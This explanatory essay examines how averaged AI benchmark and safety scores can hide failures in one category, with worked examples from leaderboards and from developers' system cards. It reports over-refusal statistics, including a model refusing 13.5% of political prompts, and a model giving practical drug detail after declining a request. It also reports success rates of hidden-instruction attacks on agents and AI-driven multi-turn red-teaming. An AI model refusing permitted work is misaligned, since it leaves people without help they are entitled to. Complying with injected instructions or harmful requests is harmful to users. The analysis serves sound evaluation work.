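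When Artificial Analysis introduced v4.2 of its index in early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. In v4.3, introduced later that month, both scored 53, rounded to a whole number. The new version replaced tests that made up 15% of the total weight. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 52.0%, a lead that adds 0.7 index points in Astra's favour at the test's 10% weight. Astra also scored higher on AutomationBench-AA, while Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. How much the switch narrowed the gap also depends on how the two models did on the tests it removed.

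Fable and Astra can therefore tie at 53 and still suit different users. Someone who wants help with long office projects has a reason to prefer Fable, while someone who wants an agent to operate a computer's command line has a reason to prefer Astra. Astra also costs less than half as much, averaging $3.26 per index task compared with $7.63 for Fable.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. In August, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 on v4.1.1, which had the same tests as v4.1 but updated graders. On v4.3 it scored 51. The score fell because the tests changed, so plotting both numbers on one line would wrongly suggest that the model got worse.

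The index also depends on less visible choices of unit. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, so the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the test's influence without changing its stated weight.

Two of the other tests differ in how they treat partly finished work. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for each objective completed, but scores the task zero if the model breaks a rule. Astra scores 68.5% by that measure but completed every objective on only 41.6% of the tasks. GDP.pdf gives no partial credit. The weighted mean combines the two kinds of percentage.

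Artificial Analysis has good reasons for changing the mix of tests. Top models were scoring near the maximum on GPQA, so it no longer separated them, and tests with private questions or answers are harder for developers to train on. The share of the weight given to these private tests rose from 20% in v4.1 to 45% in v4.3. The company also says it held back updates to keep the index stable while developers were launching major models. A fixed list of tests would have made scores comparable over time, but it might have measured differences that no longer matter.

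### The case for a single number

The strongest argument for averages is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If this tendency is strong enough, most reasonable weights give similar rankings. *TasteBench* (2026), which tests predictions of how foods taste, scores models on pairs of products in 24 categories, each with 5 to 18 products. The same method came first on both the micro and macro averages, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

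Researchers study this tendency with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations between many scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found positive correlations between all the tests and a general factor that affected every one. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a single component explained 75% of the variation across eight kinds of Danish-language task. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports the same percentage for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis.

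Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning in results from HELM. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two large open models, had the highest scores for language modelling but mediocre ones for comprehension and reasoning, so no single number would describe them well. That study covered only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a review of this research. Its tests still had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another.

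A correlation of 0.56 is enough to make an average a good predictor of another average. If ten tests have an average correlation of $r$ with each other and with ten further tests, the correlation between the two ten-test averages is

$$\frac{10r}{1+9r}$$

when each test has the same spread. For $r = 0.56$ this comes to 0.93. But the same ten-test average has a correlation of only 0.72 with one new test, and explains about half of the variation in its scores. An average is therefore much better at predicting how a model will do in general than how it will do on the particular task a reader cares about.

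A common factor may also reflect the tests as much as the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* partly attributes its own result to a limitation of current evaluation, because many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Benchmark labels can be a poor guide to what the benchmarks have in common. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents, tried to predict systems' results on individual tasks. Other tasks in the same benchmark gave the better predictions for 37 of 54 benchmarks, and tasks from other benchmarks did for the remaining 17. A two-level mean that treats each benchmark as a separate ability would count some abilities twice.

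Reflection also found a dominant factor in people's ratings of chatbot answers. Its raters judged nine qualities, including clarity and tone, and a single factor had a correlation of 0.95 with their overall preferences. Raters of early versions cared most about whether an answer covered the whole request, but as the models improved, raters put more weight on whether it stayed focused. A fixed formula based on the early ratings would have gradually become less accurate.

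The evidence for a common factor comes from models that differ widely in ability, but readers often compare models that are close together. Suppose a general factor explains 75% of the variation in a test's scores across a wide range of models. Among models whose general ability varies only a third as much, the variance due to the factor is a ninth as large and the remaining variance is unchanged, so the factor explains only 25% of the variation. Two leading models, or a new release and its predecessor, are likely to be at least this close, so most of the difference between them on any one test may be specific to that test.

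## How can an average hide a failure in one category?

Model B in the invented table has a slightly higher micro average than model A, although it fails on five times as many drug prompts. An average can hide a failure like this when the category has little weight, when gains in other categories offset the failure, when the test leaves the category out, or when the mix of categories changes between two versions of the test.

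### A small weight

If the weights stay the same, the change in the mean is the sum of each category's weight times its change:

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

An average multiplies each category's score by a weight, which is $1/K$ in a macro average of $K$ categories and the category's share of the items in a micro average. If the score in one of 16 equally weighted categories falls by 20 points and the others stay the same, the mean falls by only 1.25 points. For example, the failure rate in that category could rise from 3% to 23% while the mean score falls from 97% to 95.75%.

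A fall in one category can go unnoticed if it is no larger than the margin of error for the change in the mean, divided by that category's weight. With 16 equally weighted categories and a margin of ± 0.5 points, an 8-point fall in one category by itself lowers the mean by 0.5 points, which is within the margin.

More items would shrink that margin, but a failure in one category would still be easier to detect in that category's own score than in the mean. Suppose the $K$ categories have equal numbers of items and similar error rates. If one category's score falls and the others stay the same, the mean falls by $1/K$ as much, while its standard error is $1/\sqrt{K}$ that of a single category. Measured in standard errors, the fall is therefore $\sqrt{K}$ times smaller in the mean. With 16 categories, a fall of 6 standard errors in one category is only 1.5 standard errors in the mean, below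 the usual threshold of 1.96.

### Gains elsewhere

In the invented table, the fall on drugs is large enough to lower the micro average by 1.6 points, but gains in the other categories cancel it:

| Category | Share of prompts | Change, in points | Effect on the micro average | Effect on the macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 20% | +0.5 | +0.10 | +0.1 |
| Self-harm | 10% | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
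| Weapons | 10% | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.1 |
| Fraud | 50% | +3.0 | +1.50 | +0.6 |
| Drugs | 10% | −16.0 | −1.60 | −3.2 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.10 | −2.3 |

B has 30 fewer failures than A on fraud and 32 more on drugs. The micro average counts every failure equally, which makes sense if the prompts match what people ask and all the failures are equally harmful. Otherwise, the two differences nearly cancel only because of how many prompts the developer happened to write on each subject.

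Gains can also cancel a loss in a macro average, but in this example they would have to be larger. The other four categories would need to gain 4 points each, or 16 in total, to offset the fall on drugs. Model A already scores 95% to 99% on them, so they have only 9 points left to gain in total.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) divides the college physics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into seven topics. The open model Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% overall, one point below the smaller Qwen3-4B. This small gap hides larger differences on individual topics. Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% on special relativity, compared with 71.4% for Qwen3-4B, but led by 4 to 6 points on three other topics. The percentages imply that there were only 102 questions, 14 of them on relativity, so the 21-point gap comes from three questions and could easily be due to chance.

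*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) has far more data. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in ten languages that labels each question by subject, by skill and by whether it depends on a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions and looked at pairs of models with overall accuracies within 5 points of each other. For each pair they calculated a "profile gap", the average size of the difference between the two models across the $K$ categories:

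$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |s_{1,k}-s_{2,k}|$$

The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills. The largest gap across subjects was 8.46 points. Chance inflates a profile gap because the gap is based on absolute differences, which can't cancel out, but the six broad subjects have so many questions that chance probably accounts for only about a point. Of all the pairs, 29.5% had one order in science and the opposite order in art and sports.

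A fine-tuned language model assigned the subject labels and was right about 87% of the time on a validation set. Random labelling errors would mix the subjects and make the models' profiles look more alike, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

### A missing category

If the developer had left out the 200 drug prompts, A would have scored 96.7% on the remaining 1,800 and B 98.6%. The improvement would be statistically significant, at 3.7 standard errors, and more prompts on the same four subjects would only make it look more certain.

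A benchmark's name may not show which skills it leaves untested. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They had four language models classify a sample of 2,155 questions as testing either knowledge or analysis. In four of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, and in a fifth, more than 95% tested analysis. A model that knows cybersecurity vocabulary but can't analyse an attack could therefore do well on half of these benchmarks.

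Benchmarks can also cover subjects that their descriptions don't suggest. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English questions fall outside the stated subjects of their benchmarks. For example, a benchmark for using software tools includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams.

### A change in the mix

When a developer revises a test, the weights can change as well as the scores. With $w_k$ and $s_k$ for the old weights and scores, and $w'_k$ and $s'_k$ for the new ones, the change in the mean has two parts:

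$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(s'_k-s_k)}_{\text{change in scores}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,s'_k}_{\text{change in mix}}$$

Suppose the developer tested A on the original 2,000 prompts, then cut the drug prompts from 200 to 50 before testing B. If B's category scores stay the same, its micro average is 98.1% instead of 96.7%. B then seems to score about 1.5 points higher than A, which scored 96.6%, but nearly all of that difference comes from having fewer drug prompts.

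Retesting A on the new version makes the comparison fair, but the average still hides the failure. A would score 96.6%, just 1.4 points behind B, because drugs now make up only 2.7% of the prompts.

If the mix of questions changes enough between tests, the mean can rise while the score in every category falls. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose a model scores 99% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Its mean is 89.5%. If its successor scores 5 points lower on both kinds, but only a tenth of the questions in the new test are hard, the mean rises to 92.1%.

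The mix of subjects varies between benchmarks with similar aims. By BenchHub's labels, more than half of MMLU's questions are about the humanities and social sciences, compared with 25.5% of those in Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model may therefore score lower on KMMLU than on MMLU because it is worse at Korean or at science.

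BenchHub measured the effect of the mix by drawing sets of 1,000 questions from the same pool in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of two existing benchmarks. This was repeated 100 times. On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points between the four methods in English and by 4.95 points in Korean. A model's typical rank also changed significantly in just over half of the comparisons between two methods. That share depends partly on the number of repetitions, and 100 is enough to detect quite small changes in rank, so the shifts in accuracy are more useful.

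### Harmony

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called Harmony, which combines the category scores and weights into one number for how evenly a model performs. Let $\mu$ be the weighted mean. Each category first gets a share $p_k$ that depends on its weight and on how close its score is to the mean:

$$p_k = \frac{w_k\,e^{-\left((s_k-\mu)/b\right)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\left((s_j-\mu)/b\right)^2}}$$

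Harmony is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is divided, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The constant $b$ determines how quickly a category loses its share as its score moves away from the mean. It is 2 percentage points or 1.48 times the median distance of the category scores from their own median, whichever is larger.

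In the invented table, A has a Harmony of 0.80 and B has 0.45, so Harmony shows a problem that the micro average hides. But it doesn't show which category is responsible, and an unusually high score in one category lowers it just as an unusually low one does. Unequal category sizes also lower it. A model with the same score in all five categories would have a Harmony of only 0.84, because half the prompts are about fraud.

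Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped the questions by how similar a model's predicted probabilities for the answers were, rather than by official category. When they grouped the questions by text similarity instead, the Harmony scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the originals but differed from them by 0.11 on average, so small differences in Harmony mean little.

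They then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing between 5% and 50% of the questions, choosing those that closely resembled others and removing the most where Harmony was low. This usually raised Harmony. Scores stayed fairly stable on benchmarks that already had high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On low-Harmony benchmarks such as PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, scores often changed by a statistically significant amount.

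The pattern was the same when the researchers removed an equal share of questions from every benchmark. This check matters because removing more questions would tend to change a score more, whatever the benchmark's Harmony. The experiment shows that some scores depend heavily on the mix of questions, but not that the rebalanced mix is the right one, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't recommend pruning as a way to build benchmarks.

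### Tasks scored by different rules

A failure can also disappear before anyone calculates the average, if the tasks have different scoring rules. In one task from CTI-Bench, a benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, models must identify the weakness behind a software vulnerability. The scoring program leaves out any answer it can't read. Google's Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, and because both were correct, it scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. In a plain mean of five tasks, that choice would change the result by about 20 points.

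Neither score is a good measure of the model's ability. When Berriche and colleagues retested Gemma-4 using the same procedure for every model, it scored 70.9%.

The researchers also found other mismatches between CTI-Bench and a similar benchmark, AthenaBench. In tasks that ask which group carried out an attack, one CTI-Bench rule gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. Scores differed by up to 70 points depending on the scoring rule. In tasks that rate the severity of vulnerabilities, CTI-Bench reports an average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. After the researchers standardised the testing procedures, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one of the eight benchmarks.

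Berriche and colleagues found that a single component explained 95.25% of the variance in a matrix of scores for 23 tasks and ten models. They interpret it as a general performance factor, which seems to support averaging. But the two benchmarks ranked the models quite differently on similar tasks, with rank correlations of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. The component may largely reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The researchers standardised the columns of the matrix, which appear to be the models. If they are, tasks that are hard for every model would produce a dominant component even if the best model differed from task to task.

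Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeave*, tested a memory system for AI agents and avoided mixing scoring rules by averaging each metric separately over three language models. Even these averages hide some variation. Their system had the highest average on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but with one of the three models it scored 73.7 to a competitor's 74.1, a difference well within the spread of the results.

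### Three tests on ten leaderboards

Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how often the model with the better average also has a broader claim to be better. The study took the top 20 models on each of eight leaderboards, and 14 models on two others, and compared every pair. It applied three tests to the model with the better average:

- The effect size is the mean difference between the models across tasks, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It should be above 0.2.
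- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average has the better score. It should be above 0.6.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost that model its lead. It should be above 0.2.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one test. The last column below shows the result if the win rate has to exceed only 0.5:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragile | Fragile, with win rate at 0.5 |
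|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam subjects) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 35% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 36% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 48% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% | 59% |
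| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% | 59% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% | 55% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

TabArena covers predictions from data in tables, and TSFM-Bench covers time-series forecasts. Across all ten leaderboards, 891 of the 1,702 comparisons (52%) were fragile. The rate was below half on four leaderboards, including both for general language models. But comparisons were more often fragile near the top of the ranking, where authors are most likely to claim the best performance to date. On HELM MMLU, 53% of comparisons among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

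Adding tasks didn't make the comparisons less fragile. When Oh repeated the HELM MMLU analysis with only seven subjects, 30% of comparisons were fragile, a smaller share than with all 57.

One could object that the standard is too strict, because failing any one of the three tests makes a comparison fragile. Oh replies that the tests describe common assumptions about a winner and aren't requirements for publication. Oh also defends the thresholds as lenient, since an effect size of 0.2 is small by convention and earlier researchers recommended a probability of at least 0.75 that one method beats another before claiming that it is better.

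The results partly support this defence. The breakdown test alone fails 47% of all comparisons, so combining it with the other tests adds fairly little. But the breakdown test is stricter than its threshold makes it look. If the differences between two models are normally distributed across many tasks, removing the fifth of the tasks where the winner leads by most lowers the mean difference by 0.35 standard deviations. The winner then needs an effect size of about 0.35 to pass, well above the 0.2 that the effect-size test requires.

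To test the sensitivity of the results, Oh also changed one threshold at a time. On HELM MMLU, the share of fragile comparisons stayed above 30% throughout. In the paper's table, with the win-rate threshold at 0.5, five of the ten leaderboards are below 50% and the overall rate falls to 49%. This contradicts Oh's statement that the rates for all ten remain above 50% even with the most lenient thresholds. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than "more than half".

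These tests need careful interpretation when one category matters more than the others. In the invented table, A leads on the macro average by 2.3 points, with an effect size of 0.30. It fails the other two tests because it wins only one of the five categories, drugs, and removing that category would put B ahead. Those failures are a good reason not to claim that A is better across all categories. But a developer deciding whether to release B should not dismiss the drugs result as an outlier.

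## How do AI developers report safety results by category?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful prompts, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is only 1.4 points, but it means Mythos Preview failed about three times as often. Below the tables, Anthropic attributes almost all of the difference to one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

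Anthropic doesn't state how much the illegal substances category counts towards the overall rate. The models differ by more than 20 points in that category and by 1.43 points overall, so if the category explains the whole gap, its weight is at most 1.43/20, or about 7%. One of 16 equally weighted categories would have a weight of 6.25%, which is within that limit. With that weight and a 26% failure rate on illegal substances, Mythos Preview would have averaged 99.4% on everything else, about the same as Opus 4.6.

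A second test supports this explanation. Anthropic also ran a set of harder prompts that didn't include illegal substances, and the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%, a gap of 0.05 points. On the standard test, which included that category, the gap was 0.73 points in English and as much as 1.83 points in Chinese. Because the harder prompts were all in English, the 0.05-point gap should be compared with the 0.73-point one.

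The tables in the card divide the standard test in two other ways, by language and by whether the model reasons at length before answering ("thinking"):

| Division of the results | Where it appears | Mythos Preview's harmless response rate |
|---|---|---|
| By language | table | 97.53% (Chinese) to 98.06% (Hindi) |
| By thinking mode | table | 97.35% with thinking, 98.33% without |
| Illegal substances | one sentence of text | below 75% |

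The card has a table for every difference except the largest. A reader who looked only at the tables would see a model that was slightly worse in all seven languages, but not that the substances prompts had lowered each score. The substances category might also explain the difference between thinking modes. Because it has a weight of one sixteenth, its harmless response rate would have to be about 16 points lower with thinking than without, but the card has no figures to check this.

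The regression was visible only because Anthropic had just added the category. Anthropic added it to measure and encourage improvement, including in models for general release. Without those prompts, Mythos Preview would probably have looked as safe as Opus 4.6.

### The same category in later cards

In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on the API without a system prompt, 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic again mentions illegal substances, saying that they account for most of the gap, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence, but this time it doesn't give a failure rate for the category. If the 16 policy areas have equal weights, Fable 5.1 must have scored at least 13 points below Opus 5 on illegal substances for that category to account for more than half of the gap.

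Disordered eating has its own table, so a reader can estimate how much it affects the overall rate. Fable 5.1 scored 95.69% and Opus 5 scored 96.89%. A 1.2-point drop in one of 16 equally weighted categories lowers the overall rate by less than 0.1 points. Child safety and suicide also have their own tables, and Fable 5.1 scored within 0.1 points of Opus 5 on both.

Anthropic reports that when the model failed on requests about illegal substances, it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one test, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Some readers would consider that a failure and others sensible harm reduction, so the description is useful to both. But the description doesn't show whether such answers made up most of the failures.

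Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in the summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 card that the harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, "mainly on requests about illegal substances". Anthropic had now named this category as the main reason for a lower score in three cards within six months. Readers can't tell whether results in the category got better or worse over that time, because the only figures are April's "more than 25%" and "less than 5%".

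Samples seem large enough to report results by policy area. If Fable 5.1's margin of ± 0.73 points is the half-width of a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 3,600 independent prompts, or about 230 per policy area. A score of 75% on 230 prompts has a margin of about 6 points. If 0.73 is instead one standard error, there would be only about 60 prompts per area and a margin of 11 points, which is still small enough to detect a 20-point regression. Anthropic already publishes less certain results, such as a score of 60% (± 14%) for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

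The shorter summaries for the public are even more selective. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website that condenses the system cards, covers different subjects for different models. The safeguards summary for Opus 5.5 covers disordered eating, where the model scored 95.64% on the API compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. The summary for Fable 5.1 covers suicide and self-harm. Neither mentions illegal substances, which were the main cause of the lower overall scores according to the full cards. The Hub refers readers to the cards, but someone who read only the Hub would miss the largest known weakness in this test.

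Anthropic combines the results for different categories into one number in some tests. Its card for Fable 5.1 describes a test of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Fable 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, which is 96 tasks, and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The 16 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not refuse could be spread across the three areas or could all involve surveillance, and a developer would respond to the two cases differently.

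### Long conversations

Anthropic gives more detail by category for its tests of longer conversations, in which another AI model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. It reports a separate appropriate response rate for each risk area and warns readers not to compare rates across areas, because each area has its own grading rules. In a new test of influence operations, for example, the model fails if it gives part of the help a user wants, even if it never completes the request.

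For three of these areas, the Anthropic card also has scores for single harmful requests. Fable 5.1's results were:

| Risk area | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Single requests, Claude.ai | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6%) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14%) | 100% | 94% (± 7%) |
| Elections | 99.67% | 90% (± 5%) | 100% | 88% (± 6%) |

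The warning means that scores of 60% on suicide and 90% on elections don't show that the model handles suicide worse, because the rules for suicide may be stricter. But a reader can compare the API with Claude.ai within one area. In that comparison, the system prompt seems to help a great deal with suicide and not at all with elections.

A table covering only single requests would also have given a misleading picture of how Fable 5.1 handles suicide and self-harm. The model failed on fewer than one in a hundred single requests but on four in ten conversations, though part of that gap may come from differences in the grading rules. Results split by subject can still miss a weakness if the test doesn't include the kind of exchange in which it appears.

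Because each area has its own score, Anthropic can report gains and losses together. In conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, differences that could easily have cancelled out in an average.

Results in an area are harder to follow over time because Anthropic revises the tests one by one. It updated the surveillance conversations for Claude Sonnet 5, then replaced the influence operations test for Fable 5.1.

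### OpenAI's hard prompts

OpenAI puts more of the category results in tables. Its card for GPT-6 Astra lists separate scores for different types of harmful request, so readers can see a regression on hate that OpenAI says is not statistically significant. OpenAI also warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult and that the error rates don't reflect ordinary traffic.

The warning matters for anyone who wants to estimate risk from a score. Suppose a model scores 90% in one category, which means it fails on one in ten of the difficult prompts. If only one in a thousand real requests on that subject is as difficult, and the model handles all the others safely, it fails on one request in 10,000. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these rates is closer to what users will experience.

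Hard prompts make it easier to compare models, though. By the earlier formula for separate samples, a test needs about 2,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, but only about 200 for a rise from 10% to 20%. A developer with a limited budget for each category can therefore learn more from prompts that models sometimes fail.

The way a developer finds those prompts can favour the new model. If the developer collects requests that the old model handled badly, the old model will score low. The new model may then look better overall even if it fails just as often on prompts the test leaves out. Adding prompts that each model is known to fail would reduce this bias, but the developer usually knows of fewer failures for a model it has just trained.

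A second test on more typical prompts helps show how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI included one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, alongside the categories of difficult prompts. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) still called that card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. Length is a poor guide to how fully a card reports results by category, because Anthropic's long cards leave out the score for illegal substances.

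### Harmless responses and over-refusals

A developer could combine the harmless response rate and the over-refusal rate into one safety score, for example by averaging the first with the share of acceptable prompts that the model answered. A model that refused everything would then score 50%, and so would one that answered everything, although the first would need to refuse less and the second would need to refuse more.

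Real models differ in the same way, though by less. In a test of Claude as a coding agent, Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Refused malicious requests | Completed acceptable requests | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.31% | 93.84% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% | 89.2% |

The card doesn't report the mean. The models' means are within 0.6 points of each other, although Opus 4.6 refused more of the malicious requests and failed on more than twice as many of the acceptable ones. A company worried about misuse might prefer Opus 4.6, while a security team that tests its own network would probably prefer Sonnet 4.6.

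The two rates often move together, because anything that makes a model more cautious tends to affect both. On Claude.ai, the system prompt includes safety instructions. The Anthropic tables for Fable 5.1 and three other models show how both rates differ from those on the API:

| Model | Harmless response rate, in points | Over-refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +4.86 | +0.34 |
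| Claude Opus 5 | +2.20 | +0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.53 | +0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +2.60 | +0.58 |

Fable 5.1 had the largest gain in harmless responses and the smallest rise in over-refusals. Sonnet 5 gained about half as much on harmful prompts, but its over-refusals rose almost three times as much.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they could do. If a share $h$ of sensitive requests is harmful, $H$ is the harmless response rate and $R$ is the over-refusal rate, then the expected cost per request is

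$$h\,(1-H)\,C_{\text{harm}} + (1-h)\,R\,C_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $C_{\text{harm}}$ is the cost of helping with a harmful request and $C_{\text{refusal}}$ is the cost of refusing an acceptable one. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 sensitive requests are harmful and the test scores apply. The Claude.ai system prompt would then prevent about 5 harmful answers from Fable 5.1 and cause about 34 unnecessary refusals. That is clearly worth it for requests about weapons, but perhaps not for questions about legal medicines. A merged score would build in one value of $h$ and one ratio of costs for every subject.

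Over-refusal rates also need to be broken down by category. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of acceptable prompts, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the refused prompts were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Most users would rarely notice, but a chemist or someone who helps trafficking victims might be refused much more often than average.

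Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of acceptable prompts in Anthropic's standard test, the lowest rate of the three models. But in a separate test of political even-handedness, it refused 13.5% of prompts, compared with 4.0% for Opus 4.6. The low over-refusal rate was accurate for the subjects in the standard test, but it didn't apply to political argument.

A model can also improve on one rate while getting worse on the other. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. The card for Opus 5.5 reports a similar result for coding agents. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped with acceptable security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

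### When the best result matters more than the average

A good average in a table of harmful requests can hide one category with bad results. In tests of dangerous abilities, where lower scores are safer, a low average can hide one task that the model does extremely well.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one with the coloured safety table, also reports results on a set of AI research engineering tasks. Scores are scaled so that 1 equals a human expert's reference result. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, below the alert threshold at which Google DeepMind would treat the model as close to a dangerous capability. But on one task, making a program run faster, the model's version took 47 seconds and the human reference took 94.

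Very different models can have the same average of 1.27. If there were five tasks, one model could score 1.27 on all of them without being far better than the expert at any, while another could score 1.0 on four and far outperform the expert on the fifth with 2.35.

Google DeepMind has good reasons to judge by the average. It is testing for the danger that AI could take over or greatly speed up AI research, which involves many kinds of work. If a project has five stages of equal length and a model halves the time for one of them, the project still takes 90% as long as before, and it would take 80% as long even if the model finished that stage instantly. Luck is also likely to inflate the best of several scores, as it does a bold score.

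But those arguments are weaker for this task. Luck can't explain much of the result if the faster program still takes 47 seconds when someone reruns it. A company that trains many models could also reuse the improvement, and might save time on every run. And the other tasks may have lower scores because the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions for them, in which case the average understates what the model could do.

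The right summary depends on how the abilities combine to cause harm. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on one task and 20% on each of four others, while a second model has a 35% chance on all five. Both average 35%. If the tasks are independent, the chances of succeeding at all of them, and at one or more, are

$$\prod_k p_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\prod_k (1-p_k)$$

The uneven model has a 0.15% chance of completing all five tasks and a 98% chance of completing at least one. The even model's chances are 0.5% and 88%. So the even model is more dangerous if an attacker has to complete all five tasks, and the uneven one is more dangerous if completing any one is enough.

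Developing a new biological weapon is closer to the first case. Anthropic found that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 outperformed the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. But Haiku 5.5 had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences, and it also had trouble with longer research tasks. Anthropic therefore placed it below Opus 5 in this area despite the one high score, which seems reasonable.

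Attacks on AI agents are closer to the second case, because the attacker can choose where to strike. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time overall. The rate was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. For a company that wants an agent to control a computer, the 24.4% rate is a better guide to the risk than the overall rate.

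Success rates also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per task. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer tasks and succeeded twice against Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.07%, or two out of 2,800 attempts. The two successes were on different tasks, so the attacker succeeded on 14% of the tasks. This per-task rate is more relevant to a persistent attacker. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave both kinds of rate for this type of test.

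There is a strong case for letting either the average score or the score on a single task cross an alert threshold. An alert leads to more testing, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. A final decision that a model has reached a dangerous level needs more evidence, including whether the ability also appears in the other tasks needed to cause the harm.

### Public benchmarks that grade by hazard

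Independent safety benchmarks usually break their results into more categories than developers do. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate, privacy and suicide. Instead of percentages, it gives a grade for each hazard and one overall. Most of the grades depend on how often a model's responses violate the rules compared with a reference system:

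| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
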